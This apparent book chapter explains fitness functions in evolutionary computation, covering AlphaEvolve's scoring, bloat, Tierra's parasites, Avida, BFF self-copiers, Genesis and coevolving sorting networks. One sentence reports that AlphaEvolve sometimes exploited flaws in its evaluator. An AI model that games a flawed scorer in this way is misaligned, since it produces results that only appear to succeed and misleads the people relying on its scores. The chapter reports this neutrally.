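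Partial rewards cause less trouble when the experimenter can check the final answer exactly. In *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) used AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which LLMs write the variations, on the kissing number problem, which asks how many equal spheres can touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping. If the score were the number of spheres in a valid arrangement, most small improvements would leave it unchanged. So they fixed the number of spheres in advance and measured the total overlap, which changes with every small improvement. For spheres of radius 1, they added 2 − d for every pair whose centres were a distance d less than 2 apart. Once the total fell below about 10⁻²⁰, they could use standard mathematical results to show that an exact arrangement existed nearby.

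### Two objectives

In the previous section power use rose along with distance because nobody had scored it. The simplest remedy is a weighted sum, such as

score = distance − w × power

where w says how many metres one watt is worth. Here are four controllers with invented numbers:

| Controller | Distance (metres) | Power (watts) | Score at w = 0.06 | Score at w = 0.09 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K | 6.0 | 60 | 2.4 | 0.6 |
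| L | 4.0 | 40 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| M | 3.0 | 20 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| N | 2.5 | 45 | −0.2 | −1.55 |

K wins for any weight below 0.075 and M for any weight above it. An experimenter who is unsure whether a watt is worth 6 or 9 centimetres therefore does not know whether she prefers K or M. L never wins, because it would need a weight above 0.1 to beat K and below 0.05 to beat M.

Pareto selection removes the need to choose a weight. One candidate dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. L walks farther than N on less power, so L dominates N. No candidate dominates K, L or M, so these three form the Pareto front. The program gives candidates on the front priority as parents, and many algorithms break ties in favour of candidates that have few others near them, which spreads the population along the front.

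The method becomes less effective as the number of objectives grows. Among 100 random candidates whose scores on different objectives are unrelated, about 5 are on the Pareto front with two objectives and about 44 with five. When nearly half the population ties for first place, there is little selection left. Someone still has to pick a robot from the front at the end, although by then she can see how much she must give up on the other objectives for each extra metre.

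Extra objectives may help even if the experimenter cares about only one. In the white paper introducing AlphaEvolve, Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) found that scoring programs on several metrics often improved the results on the one that mattered. They suggest that programs that do well on different metrics tend to work differently, which gives the LLM more varied examples to build on.

### Bloat

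When the candidates are programs, they tend to accumulate code that does nothing, such as a term multiplied by zero. Growth in size without a matching improvement in score is called bloat.

One cause of program growth is that useless code can protect useful code. Suppose a program has ten instructions that all matter, and each offspring gets one random change. Every change affects one of them. If the program also has thirty useless instructions, only a quarter of the changes affect instructions that matter, so three quarters of its offspring keep the parent's score. The padded program leaves more successful descendants even though its score is no higher. Padding gives no such protection if every instruction has its own fixed chance of changing. Programs may also grow because there are many more long programs than short ones that do the same thing.

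The standard countermeasure subtracts a penalty for length:

score = quality − c × length

With a penalty c of 0.1 points per instruction, deleting the thirty useless instructions gains 3 points. But adding five new instructions that improve quality by 0.4 points loses 0.1 overall, so selection removes them, even if they could have led to something better. Early in a run, when no program does anything useful, a heavy penalty can fill the population with tiny programs that do nothing.

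Treating length as a separate objective in Pareto selection removes the need to choose c, but the shortest program is then always on the front, even if it is useless. Milder options are to set a hard limit on length or to use length only to break ties.

### Cheaper substitutes for the test

The full test is often too slow to run on every candidate. One option is to fit an approximate model to the scores of candidates already tested and use it to predict the scores of new ones. The program then runs the full test only on the candidates with the best predicted scores. The model tends to be least reliable for designs unlike any tested before, and those may be the most interesting.

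A simulator is a more detailed substitute. Nelson and colleagues held that robotics work done only in simulation was not fully validated, but noted that adding noise to the simulator helps controllers work on real robots. Google used AlphaEvolve to evolve a rule for assigning jobs to machines in its data centres, scoring candidates in a simulator built from historical snapshots of the workload. The winning rule also outperformed the existing one on recent data not used during evolution. Novikov and colleagues report that, once deployed, it recovered an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources that would otherwise have sat idle, and that this confirmed the simulator's results.

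Short tests can also screen candidates before longer ones. If a full test takes an hour, testing 1,000 candidates takes 1,000 hours. A one-minute screen that passes 10% of them reduces this to about 117 hours. AlphaEvolve offers this as an "evaluation cascade", in which a program has to do well on easy cases before it is tested on harder ones. However, the screen may become the real fitness function for most of the population. For example, it will reject a controller that starts slowly but would walk a long way in the full test.

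The screen can also check for forbidden code. Google Cloud's *Logical architecture of an evaluation harness for AlphaEvolve*, a guide for customers, recommends three gates. Code with syntax errors or security violations gets a flat penalty, such as −10¹², and goes no further. Code that runs gets partial credit for the share of functional tests it passes, and the evaluator measures performance only for correct code. It then combines the results into one number. Tournament selection can handle a penalty that large because it uses only the order of the scores, but the penalty would break roulette-wheel selection, which picks candidates in proportion to their scores.

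Some qualities are hard to put into code. In what roboticists call breeder training, a person watches the candidates and decides which did well. She doesn't need to write down a criterion, but she still applies her own idea of how to do the task, and she gets tired. Judging 100 candidates for ten seconds each over 50 generations takes about 14 hours. An LLM can do the judging instead. AlphaEvolve can use separate LLM calls to grade a quality such as the simplicity of a program, and either add the grade to the scores or discard programs that fall short. This takes little human effort, but the grade is a judgment about the program, whereas the other scores come from running it.

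### How AlphaEvolve works

AlphaEvolve has the same cycle as the walking robots, with different parts. The user supplies a starting program, marks the sections that may change, and writes a function called `evaluate` that returns one or more scores. Then the system repeats these steps:

1. It draws a parent program from a database, along with some other earlier programs as inspiration.
2. It puts them into a prompt with their scores and any advice from the user.
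3. An LLM proposes changes, usually as pieces of code to find and the code to replace them with.
4. The system applies the changes, runs `evaluate` on the new program and stores the result in the database.

The first version of AlphaEvolve used two LLMs, Gemini 2.0 Flash for many quick suggestions and Gemini 2.0 Pro for fewer, better ones. Programs with higher scores are more likely to become parents, but the database also preserves variety. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) mentions program length and code complexity as properties the database can use to do this.

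Novikov and colleagues tested whether AlphaEvolve needs evolution by giving the LLM the same starting program every time instead of its own best earlier work. Results got significantly worse on both problems they tried. Results also got worse when they used only a small LLM or left background information out of the prompt. So AlphaEvolve's success depends partly on selection and partly on the LLM's knowledge, as Godfrey-Smith's remark about non-random variation suggests.

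AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices (grids of numbers) with complex entries using 48 multiplications. Strassen's method from 1969 needs 49 when applied twice. Methods with fewer than 49 already existed, but they could not be applied repeatedly to larger matrices. The fitness function measured both the lowest number of multiplications a program reached and the share of random starts that reached it, so a program that got to 49 more reliably could score higher before any program got to 48.

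### Evolving an answer or a search

The matrix programs searched for a multiplication method rather than being one themselves. Georgiev and colleagues, who tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems, explain that if each program directly builds one candidate answer, every slow and expensive LLM call yields only one answer to score. In what they call search mode, each program is a search method that runs for a fixed time, for example 100 seconds, and is scored on the best object it finds. If checking an object takes a tenth of a millisecond, one LLM call is enough to test a million candidates.

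The search usually starts from the best object found so far, so a program's score depends on when it runs. Broad searches tend to score best early and fine adjustments later, and several different programs in sequence often produce the final object. The time limit is also part of the fitness function, because a method that needs 200 seconds to produce an improvement gets no credit for it in a 100-second test. Longer limits slow the search. At 1,000 seconds, an example given by Novikov and colleagues, 5,000 programs would take 58 days on one machine. *ThetaEvolve* (2025) notes that evaluation is often the bottleneck for this reason, and that AlphaEvolve therefore runs many evaluations in parallel.

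In a third option, generalizer mode, each program must build a good answer for any size of problem, and its score is averaged over many sizes. This is harder, but the results are easier for mathematicians to read. One construction from this mode inspired a separate paper by Terence Tao, one of the study's authors.

AlphaEvolve matched the best known result on most of the 67 problems and beat it on several:

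| Quantity | Better if | Previous best | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spheres touching a central sphere in 11 dimensions | Higher | 592 | 593 |
| Bound on how high the overlap of a function with its shifted mirror image must rise | Lower | 1.50992 | 1.5032 |
| Bound on how closely that overlap can resemble a flat block | Higher | 0.88922 | 0.961 |
| Bound for Erdős's minimum overlap problem | Lower | 0.380927 | 0.380924 |
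| Bound on the size of sets whose differences cover every number from 1 to n | Lower | 2.6571 | 2.6390 |

Some of these gains are tiny, and not all of them were AlphaEvolve's alone. On the flat-block problem, it first reached 0.8962 in a quick experiment, and Boyer and Li independently reached 0.9016 with another method. The researchers then ran AlphaEvolve for several more hours, and it reached 0.961.

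Advice made a large difference. AlphaEvolve beat the old bound in the last row only after the researchers gave it code for a known construction. On another problem, it found a better answer once they simply told it that one existed. Experts on a problem always got much better results than other users. On the mirror-image problem, a cheap LLM needed about twice as many calls as an expensive one but still beat the published bound for a few dollars.

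Georgiev and colleagues concluded that the system is good at finding constructions within reach of current mathematics, but probably the wrong tool where progress needs a deep new idea. It did best when the score was smooth enough to improve gradually, and in some runs it exploited flaws in the evaluator.

Outside mathematics, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), a company account of the system's first year, reports that the system helped raise the share of cases in which a neural network found a workable solution to a power-grid problem from 14% to over 88%. It also reports that the system reduced one type of DNA-sequencing error by 30%. The company chose which successes to include, so these results give little indication of how often the system fails.

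Reports differ on how much work it takes to write a fitness function. Georgiev and colleagues usually needed no more than a few hours to set up a problem. But *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), which examines how people use AlphaEvolve for mathematics, describes experts who spent many months discovering the constraints and rewards that led it to valid solutions. Both can be true if writing a good fitness function takes much longer than writing a first version.

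### Scoring fit and simplicity

In *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs*, Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026) used AlphaEvolve with a two-part score to search for readable programs that predict a player's moves in repeated rock-paper-scissors. They used records of 411 people playing 300-round games against 15 kinds of bot, and had several LLMs play the same bots.

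Half of the score measured how well a program predicted moves in games that had not been used to fit its parameters. The other half was Halstead effort, a formula that estimates how hard code is to understand from the number and variety of its operations and values. The researchers kept the Pareto front of the two. Many programs on it predicted almost equally well but differed greatly in complexity, so they took the simplest one whose predictive score was within 0.005 of the best. (Random guessing scores 0.333.)

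The program chosen for humans tracks how often the opponent plays each move. The programs chosen for two Gemini models track how often each move follows each previous move, and the one for GPT-5.1 keeps an even larger table. These three LLMs also beat the simpler bots more often than people did, and Wang and colleagues suggest that the LLMs did better because they modeled the opponent in more detail.

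The researchers present the programs as hypotheses, not established mechanisms. Part of the difference between the human and LLM programs could come from how the researchers scored and chose them. The human program describes the average of 411 people, whereas each LLM program describes a single model. If a minority of the people did track sequences of moves, adding this to the human program might improve its predictions by less than 0.005, and the selection rule would leave it out.

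## Selection by competition for computing time, memory and energy

Under emergent selection, programs that copy themselves compete for processor time and memory. If all programs live equally long, a lineage's growth depends on two quantities:

copies per round = processor time received per round / processor time needed per copy

Suppose two programs each get enough computing time per round to execute 2,400 instructions. One needs 800 instructions to copy itself and makes three copies, while the other needs 600 and makes four. Once memory is full, every new copy replaces an old program, so the slower lineage eventually dies out.

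### Tierra

The best-known system of this kind is Thomas Ray's Tierra. Ray (1991), in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, describes a simulated computer whose memory, the "soup", holds 60,000 instructions. (He simulated the computer partly so that nothing that evolved in it could run on a real one as a virus.) Each run starts with a single handwritten program of 80 instructions, the ancestor, which reproduces in four steps:

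1. It searches for two short patterns that mark its beginning and end, and subtracts their addresses to get its own length.
2. It requests a block of memory of that length from Tierra's operating system.
3. It runs its copy procedure, which copies the whole program into the new block one instruction at a time.
4. It executes a "divide" instruction, which gives the copy a simulated processor of its own, and then goes back to step 2.

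The first copy takes 839 executed instructions and each later one takes 813.

One part of the operating system, the slicer, gives each program in turn a short slice of processor time. Another part, the reaper, starts deleting programs when the soup is about 80% full, always taking the one at the top of a queue. New programs join at the bottom, so they get closer to deletion as they age. A program that causes an error can move up a place, and one that successfully executes either of two difficult instructions can move down, so faulty programs tend to be deleted early. The ancestor's descendants fill the soup after about 400,000 executed instructions, when there are around 375 of them. Just after the soup fills, programs usually reproduce only once before they are deleted.

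Variation comes mainly from copying errors. One bit flips for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied, so about 3% to 8% of the ancestor's copies contain a mistake. Bits also flip at random throughout the soup, and instructions occasionally give a slightly wrong result.

Shorter programs win only if the slicer lets them. Ray made the size of a slice proportional to the program's length L raised to a power k, which he set for each run. Copying takes time roughly proportional to length, so

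reproduction rate ∝ L^k / L = L^(k − 1)

With k = 0, every program gets the same slice of processor time, so a program of 60 instructions makes four copies in the time the ancestor makes three. With k = 1, the shorter program loses this advantage, and with k above 1, longer programs do better.

Program lengths in Ray's runs depended heavily on this setting. Small programs proliferated when he favoured small size, while one run that favoured large size produced programs of more than 23,000 instructions. In size-neutral runs, lengths stayed in the 80s for between 178 million and 1.44 billion executed instructions, then jumped to between 400 and 800 within another one or two million executed instructions. Two communities died out after their dominant programs grew to between 700 and 1,400 instructions, and Ray had not lowered the mutation rate as they grew. At his usual rates, copying 1,000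 instructions produces between 0.4 and 1 error on average, so many offspring would have differed from their parents.

### Parasites, resistance and cheating

Tierra's programs cannot write to each other's memory, but they can read and run each other's code. A program jumps to its copy procedure by searching outwards for the nearest matching pattern, rather than by using a numerical address. If the program lacks that pattern, the search can end in a neighbour's code.

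In the ancestor, the pattern 1100 marks the copy procedure and 1110 marks the end of the program. A single bit flip can turn the first into the second. The program then calculates its length as 45 instead of 80 and copies only its first 45 instructions, leaving out the copy procedure. The resulting program cannot reproduce on its own, but near an ancestor it runs the ancestor's copy procedure. Under selection for small size, it multiplies faster than its host because it has less to copy. Ray compared this in the University of Delaware's *Messenger* to reading a newspaper over someone's shoulder, since the parasite takes nothing from the host. The parasite harms the host only by competing with it.

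When hosts become rare, most parasites have no copy procedure within range. Their failed searches count as errors, so the reaper deletes them sooner and the hosts recover. Ray found that the two populations rose and fell in cycles, like predators and prey.

Further types evolved in response:

| Length | Type | How it reproduces |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | Ancestor | Runs its own copy procedure |
| 45 | Parasite | Runs a neighbour's copy procedure |
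| 79 | Resistant host | Copies itself, while the 45-instruction parasite dies out around it |
| 51 | New parasite | Persists alongside the resistant host |
| 80 | Hyper-parasite | Copies itself and also takes over parasites' processors |
| 61 | Social hyper-parasite | Needs a similar program next to it in memory |
| 27 | Cheater | Intercepts control as it passes between social programs |

When a parasite runs a hyper-parasite's copy procedure, the hyper-parasite does not return control. Execution continues into code that replaces the parasite's record of its own location and length with the hyper-parasite's, so the parasite's processor then makes copies of the hyper-parasite. This drove the parasites to extinction and left a community of close relatives, in which programs evolved that could reproduce only with help from similar neighbours. Ray thought these programs spread because cooperation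 allowed them to be shorter. They were then vulnerable to the 27-instruction cheaters.

Parasites may also have preserved variety. In a single comparison, Ray switched off mutation and started a soup with self-copying programs of 20 different lengths. After 30 million instructions, only the eight shortest lengths remained. When he added one type of parasite to the same starting community, 16 lengths remained after 35 million instructions, including the parasite's.

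### Ray's case against fitness functions

Ray concluded that simulations with predefined genes and fitness functions are "dead ended, not alive". In these, the program that does the selecting also does the copying, so its criterion stays as written. In Tierra, anything that affects copying affects selection. At first only efficiency mattered. Once parasites appeared, hosts' resistance to them also mattered, and then parasites' ability to get around that resistance, although nobody had changed the rules. Ray acknowledged a drawback, quoting the theorist Cariani's warning that such devices would not be useful for our purposes because their criteria might diverge from ours.

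In *Requirements for Open-Ended Evolution in Natural and Artificial Systems*, Taylor (2015) suggests that self-reproduction achieves less than Ray hoped. He credits Tierra's write protection with making prolonged evolution possible, since programs in the earlier game Core War could overwrite each other freely. But this protection also isolates programs and limits how they can interact. The simulated processor that interprets them is also hard-coded, so it can't evolve.

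The parasites and cheaters fit Taylor's account. Their strategies were new, but all depended on Ray's built-in permission for programs to run one another's code. Tierra's programs could find new uses for that permission but could not evolve, say, a new kind of sensor, because nothing in their world would have let one work. This seems to seriously limit Ray's argument, since letting programs invent their own criteria for success does not help much if they have few ways to affect one another.

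### Avida

In Avida, each newborn program displaces an existing one, so space is always scarce. The problems that earn programs extra processor time, which Avida's users call energy, are logic functions on strings of 32 bits. In the version described by Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (2003), in *The evolutionary origin of complex features*, the reproduction rate is

(length × merit) / processor time needed per copy

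A program's merit is the product of all the rewards it has earned. Programs get computing time in proportion to their length, so longer programs are not at a disadvantage merely because they have more to copy.

The programs have only one logic instruction, nand, and have to build every function from it. Performing a function multiplies a program's processor time by 2^n, where n is the minimum number of nands the function needs. The two easiest functions therefore each double the time. The hardest, EQU, needs five nands and multiplies the time by 32. EQU compares two strings and outputs a 1 wherever they match. A program that performs all nine rewarded functions gets 2^25, or about 34 million, times as much processor time as an equally long program that performs none.

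The experimenter decides which functions to reward, so that part of selection is imposed, but there is no explicit rule for choosing parents. A mutation that adds a logic function but damages the copying code may still reduce the number of offspring, and the experimenter doesn't have to specify how much damage is acceptable.

Lenski and colleagues used Avida to test Darwin's idea that complex features evolve by modifying simpler ones that were already useful. They started each population with 3,600 copies of a 50-instruction program that could reproduce but could not perform any logic function. Each population evolved for a period equal to nearly 16,000 generations of the ancestor. Only the rewards differed:

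| Rewarded functions | Populations | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|---|
| All nine | 50 | 23 (46%) |
| All except one or two of the simpler ones | 360 | 124 (34%) |
| EQU only | 50 | 0 |

The middle row combines 36 environments, each with ten populations. EQU evolved at least once in every environment, so no particular simpler function was necessary. The populations in the last row tried an average of 21.5 million different genotypes, compared with 12.2 million when all nine functions earned rewards, so a lack of attempts does not explain their failure.

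The researchers traced the complete ancestry of one successful population. EQU appeared at the 111th step in which an offspring differed genetically from its parent. Of those steps, 45 raised reproductive success, 48 had no effect and 18 lowered it. Just before EQU appeared, one mutation destroyed a simpler function and cut the reproduction rate by more than half. Undoing that mutation in the first program with EQU also removed EQU. Only two programs ever had the harmful version, so this population came close to never evolving EQU.

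The first program to perform EQU had 60 instructions. EQU depended on 35 of them, since replacing any one with an instruction that does nothing destroyed the function. Of those 35, 22 were also needed for simpler functions. Rewards for the simpler functions helped so much because they preserved parts that EQU could later use.

One could object that the experimenters arranged the rewards to lead to EQU. Lenski and colleagues reply that evolutionary theory requires useful intermediate stages, and that EQU never evolved without them. This is a good defense of the experiment as a test of Darwin's hypothesis, but it leaves open how often an environment provides such stages when nobody has arranged them. The result is also strong evidence for engineers that partial rewards can solve the bootstrap problem.

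### Limited resources and coexisting types

In that experiment, the reward for a function stayed the same however many programs performed it. In *Adaptive Radiation from Resource Competition in Digital Organisms*, Chow, Wilke and colleagues (2004) instead had each of the nine functions give access to its own resource, which flowed in at a constant rate and which programs depleted by using it. If a resource flows in at 100 units per round, ten users get roughly 10 units each, but a thousand users get only 0.1 each. A program therefore gains from using a resource that few others use, and loses that advantage as its descendants multiply.

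Chow and colleagues kept each population at 3,000 programs, mixed them thoroughly so that location had no effect, and varied the inflow by a factor of about a million. They counted species by grouping programs that were closely related by descent. They did 25 runs at each inflow and found the most species at intermediate inflows.

At very low inflow, performing the functions took more processor time than it earned, so programs lived on the basic processor time that every program received. At very high inflow, the resources were effectively unlimited, and the fastest-reproducing type took over. At intermediate inflow, different species divided the resources among themselves. In one run with six species, the most the researchers saw, one species lived on a single resource while another used five. Species could also re-enter the community from small numbers, which shows that the mixture was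 stable and not a slow takeover.

Scarcity can therefore preserve variety or destroy it. If all programs depend on the same resource in the same way, the most efficient one tends to displace the rest. If several resources are limited separately, several types can coexist, because each type's advantage shrinks as it becomes more common. But the number of species in these runs eventually levelled off. New species still appeared occasionally, and some displaced two older ones each.

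### Self-copying programs from random code

Tierra and Avida both start with a program that someone wrote to copy itself. Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024), in *Computational Life*, started from random code. (John Koza had earlier found self-copying programs by random search in the language Lisp, according to *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025).)

Their soup contained 131,072 programs of 64 random bytes each, written in a minimal language called BFF. Only ten of the 256 possible byte values are instructions. In each epoch, the system joined programs in random pairs, ran each pair as one 128-byte program for up to 8,192 steps, and split it again. The instructions can overwrite any byte in the pair, so a program can change both itself and its partner. Nothing enters or leaves the soup, so space is the scarce resource. A program that copies itself over its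 partner turns one copy into two.

Self-copying programs took over within 16,000 epochs in 40% of 1,000 runs. With random mutation turned off and a fixed schedule of pairings, they still took over in roughly half the runs.

The researchers also tested whether self-copiers were present in the starting soup by chance. They ran 1,000 soups for only 128 epochs and saw a takeover in three. When they planted one handwritten self-copier in each soup, they saw takeovers in 22%. They concluded that self-copiers arise mostly because programs interact and modify themselves, not because of random initial code or mutation.

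Whether self-copiers appeared depended on the programming language. In a version of Forth in which a single byte can copy itself, self-copiers took over within 1,000 epochs in almost every run. In SUBLEQ, which has only one instruction, the shortest self-copier the researchers could write was 60 bytes long, and none appeared by itself even after billions of executions. They then designed a variant with a 25-byte self-copier, but none appeared in that either. Self-copiers planted in either version often took over the soup, so the obstacle was getting a first one to appear.

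Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, a follow-up from the same Google team, cast doubt on the idea that interaction is especially good at finding self-copiers. The earlier experiments detected self-copiers only after they had taken over. The follow-up tests individual programs by running them and their copies repeatedly next to random code. It compares the soup with simply drawing programs at random:

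| Method | Average number of programs tested before the first self-copier |
|---|---|
| BFF soup | 5,000,000 |
| Random bytes, all values equally likely | 29,000,000 |
| Random bytes in the proportions that the soup writes | 1,700,000 |
| Half instructions, half other bytes | 450,000 |
| The same, with the value 64 added to the instructions | 94,000 |

The best random method needed about 53 times fewer programs than the soup, but it had help from people who knew the language. The value 64 is useful because programs are 64 bytes long, so it can place the reading and writing positions at the same point in two neighbouring programs. Without this help, random drawing was almost six times slower than the soup.

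Drawing a new program also changes all of its bytes, while an interaction in the soup changes only about 1% or 2% of them until a self-copier starts to take over. Knierim and colleagues therefore tried changing only one byte in 200 at each step. With the best mixture of bytes, this took 1.9 million programs, still fewer than the soup needed. With equally likely bytes, it took 950 million, more than the soup needed.

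Interaction is still necessary for a takeover, because a self-copier that never runs next to another program has nothing to overwrite. The researchers also blocked programs from building up code out of previously copied and joined pieces, and self-copiers still appeared but did not take over. These results separate the appearance of the first self-copier, for which luck may be enough, from its spread, which depends on competition for space. The 2024 experiments had measured the two together.

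### Why novelty runs out

Open-ended evolution keeps producing new kinds of design and does not settle. Taylor reports that most artificial systems fairly soon reach a state in which nothing qualitatively new appears. He argues that variation, inheritance and differences in reproduction are not enough, and proposes five requirements:

- individuals robust enough to survive until they reproduce;
- a medium that allows practically unlimited kinds of individuals and interactions;
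- parents that can produce offspring more complex than themselves;
- mutations that often lead from one workable design to another;
- a continuing drive for change.

Avida's logic experiments meet the first requirement because the system protects programs from being overwritten while they run, but they fall well short of the second. Once a program performs all nine functions, there are no further rewards to discover, and it can improve only by reproducing more efficiently. Adding a tenth function would only postpone this problem. The drive for change also weakens when the environment stays the same, because an adapted population has little left to gain. Taylor therefore stresses living environments, in which each organism's evolution changes what works for the others. He claims that his five requirements are both necessary and sufficient, but nobody has built a system that would confirm this.

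Measuring novelty is hard because activity, complexity and variety can change separately. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues used a measure they call high-order entropy, which is roughly

variety of bytes − compressed size per byte

In a random soup, the bytes are varied and the soup cannot be compressed, so the two terms cancel out. When one program fills the soup with its copies, the soup compresses to almost nothing while its bytes remain varied, so the measure rises sharply. This makes it good for detecting a takeover, but it would also be high for a soup that contains only copies of one program and never changes again.

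In *Genesis*, Sharma (2026) measures separately whether evolution is active and whether it shows open-ended growth. Activity is measured by the fraction of genetic changes that persist for more than 500 generations, and a run counts as "sustained" if the median is at least 0.1. The test for open-ended growth is stricter and requires the complexity of the organisms' expressed traits, again estimated by compression, to keep rising. A third measure tracks how densely the population is packed in the space of possible traits, to indicate its diversity.

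### Genesis and the designer's costs

Genesis is a platform for studying evolution after the removal of fitness functions. It charges each organism a metabolic cost:

M(G) = α|G|^β + Σγ_k f_k(G)

|G| is the length of the genome, and the second term adds charges for other features f_k, each weighted by γ_k. Sharma sets α to 0.005 and β to 1.5. The length charge is then 5 for a genome of length 100 and 40 for one of length 400, so quadrupling the length multiplies the charge by eight.

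Organisms in Genesis must stay within hard resource limits. Among those that do, Genesis selects survivors by Pareto dominance on energy efficiency, resource acquisition and stability of interactions. It also adjusts how strict the limits are to keep 70–90% of the population viable. An archive stores unusual genotypes and returns them to the population when novelty falls too low.

Seven of twelve runs, each lasting 10,000 generations, remained active by the first measure. With so few runs, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate extends from 30% to 83%. Removing either the archive or the adjustment of constraints raised the failure rate from 42% to over 90%. The archive may inflate this result, because reintroducing old genotypes can itself help genetic changes persist for 500 generations.

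No run passed the stricter test. In every successful run, complexity stopped rising at a value between 140 and 155. Sharma then let organisms release a chemical that changed their surroundings, hoping this would let complexity rise further. In control runs, organisms were still penalized for releasing the chemical, but it had no effect on the environment. After 50,000 generations, measured complexity was the same in the ten real runs and the ten control runs.

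Sharma is right that Genesis has no scalar fitness, since it does not reduce an organism to one score. Sharma's claim that the designer specifies no objectives is harder to accept, because Genesis chooses survivors by Pareto dominance on three qualities that the designer chose, which is multi-objective selection. The metabolic cost also resembles the length penalty that programmers use against bloat. Genesis still seems to have a fitness function, built into its survival rule and its costs.

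The same charge has less force against Tierra. Ray's choice of k did favour certain lengths, and he imposed a criterion through the reaper's treatment of errors. But programs did their own copying, and he set no reward for parasitism or resistance to it. The charge is weaker still against BFF, because no part of the system compares programs to decide which survive. Its designers still influenced the outcome through their choice of language, as the failure of SUBLEQ shows. The conditions set for a world always favour some results over others, but they amount to a fitness function only when the system uses those preferences to rank candidates and decide which persist.

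In the next version Sharma plans, the physical laws of simulated worlds would themselves evolve, and worlds would reproduce in proportion to the complexity they sustain. This would even bring back a single score, since it is fitness-proportionate selection with worlds as the candidates and complexity as the fitness function.

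## Fitness that depends on opponents

In Tierra, hosts and parasites affected each other's success, although no one scored them. An experimenter can get a similar effect by scoring each candidate against others that are also evolving, which researchers call competitive coevolution. Fitness is then relative, because the same candidate does well against weak opponents and badly against strong ones. The main attraction of competitive coevolution is that the test gets harder as the population improves, so nobody has to plan a series of harder tasks. Taylor notes that arms races between evolving opponents push towards greater complexity, while some other pressures may bring only change.

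### Solvers and tests

Many systems use two populations, one of solvers (say, programs that sort lists) and one of tests (the lists). Each generation has four steps:

1. Run each solver on a sample of the tests.
2. Score each solver by the share of its tests that it passes.
3. Score each test by the share of solvers that fail it.
4. Choose parents within each population and vary copies of them to produce new solvers and new tests.

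When tests evolve alongside solvers, a test that 12 of 20 solvers fail leaves more offspring than one that only one solver fails, so the next solvers face more of the harder tests. Once most solvers pass those tests, the tests lose their advantage and others spread. In a game where both sides use the same kind of program, one population can supply both the players and their opponents.

### Sorting networks

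*Co-Evolving Parasites Improve Simulated Evolution as an Optimization Procedure* (Hillis, 1990) used this method to design sorting networks. A sorting network is a fixed sequence of comparators, each of which compares two positions in a list and swaps their contents if they are in the wrong order. The aim is to use as few comparators as possible. For lists of 16 items, human designers had reduced the number from 65 in 1962 to 63, then 62, and finally 60 in 1969.

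Hillis first scored each network on how many lists it sorted correctly and let the better half of the population reproduce. With 65,536 networks and up to 5,000 generations, the best result had 65 comparators. He saw two problems. Populations settled on a decent design that they could not improve without first making it worse. And after a few generations almost every network passed most of the tests, so their scores were nearly the same.

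He then let the tests evolve too and called them parasites. Each parasite was a set of 10 to 20 lists that shared a grid location with a network, and it scored a point for every list the network failed to sort. The best network now had 61 comparators, one more than the best human design. Runs with fixed tests tended to get stuck after a few hundred generations, but runs with evolving tests did not, even after tens of thousands. When a flawed design became common, tests that exposed its flaw multiplied and made it less successful. Testing also took less computation, because each network needed only a few lists per generation.

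The drop from 65 to 61 comparators may not be due to coevolution alone. Hillis also tried varying the tests over time and from place to place without evolving them, but he described only the coevolving version because it gave the most interesting results. His figures don't show how much varying the tests alone would have achieved. Human designs also helped both versions, since every initial network began with 32 comparators that most of the best known networks share. The encoding allowed no network with fewer than 60 comparators, so evolution could have equalled the human record but not beaten it.

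### Contests for a cube

In 1994 Karl Sims made his simulated creatures compete with each other instead of scoring them on a task such as swimming. Two creatures start on opposite sides of a cube and have eight simulated seconds to gain control of it. If d₁ and d₂ are their final distances from the cube, the first creature's score is

f₁ = 1 + (d₂ − d₁) / (d₁ + d₂)

A creature that ends 1 unit from the cube while its opponent is 3 units away scores 1.5, and the opponent scores 0.5. The two scores always add up to 2, so a creature can raise its score by keeping its opponent away from the cube as well as by getting close itself. If both creatures touch the cube, the one that surrounds it more wins.

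Sims also had to decide which creatures would compete. In a single population of 300, a contest between every pair would take 44,850 simulations per generation. Giving each creature one random opponent would take only 150, but a weak creature could score well against a weaker one. He got his most interesting results by having every creature face the best one from the previous generation, which took 299 simulations. In most of these runs he evolved two species that competed only with each other.

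Some creatures reached the cube by falling onto it, while others crawled or rolled. Their opponents evolved ways to push them aside, knock the cube away and follow it, or cover it up. In some runs the lead switched between species many times, but in one run a species succeeded early and the other never evolved a way to counter it. Most creatures made the same movements whatever their opponent did. Sims suspected that they had little need to adapt during a contest because they faced only one or two species. He judged the results by eye because the contests provided no simple overall measure of success.

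### Cycling, disengagement and relative progress

Without an outside measure, it is hard to know whether coevolving populations are getting better. In *Coevolutionary Dynamics in a Minimal Substrate*, Watson and Pollack (2001) studied this problem with simple number games, in which an observer can see how good each player really is.

One common failure is cycling. In rock-paper-scissors, selection favours paper when most of the population plays rock, then scissors once paper is common, and then rock again. Each new strategy beats the one it replaces, but the population keeps returning to where it started.

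Players described by numbers can have the same kind of circular relationship. Suppose that each player has two numbers, and that a contest compares only the number on which the two players are closest. Take three players:

| Player | First number | Second number | Beats |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 6 | B, by 6 to 5 on the second number |
| B | 4 | 5 | C, by 5 to 4 on the second number |
| C | 2 | 4 | A, by 2 to 1 on the first number |

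As can replace a population of Bs, and Cs can then replace the As. Each new type beats the one it replaces, yet C is worse than B on both numbers.

Progress in this example is measured only relative to opponents. Watson and Pollack distinguish a player's perceived performance from its performance on an external measure, and in this example the two move in opposite directions. A population that wins half its contests in both generation 10 and generation 500 may have improved greatly, stayed the same or got worse, because its opponents have changed too.

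Coevolution can also fail through disengagement, in which one side wins every contest and the scores no longer show which of its players are better. Watson and Pollack's "greater than" game, in which the higher number wins, shows how this happens. In *Substitution of the Fittest*, Alcaraz-Herrera and Cartlidge (2021) ran a version of the game between two populations of 25 players. Each player was a string of 100 binary digits, initially all zeros, and its number was the count of ones. When mutation favoured neither ones nor zeros, the two populations stayed close together and both reached 100, whereas mutation without selection would have taken them only to about 50.

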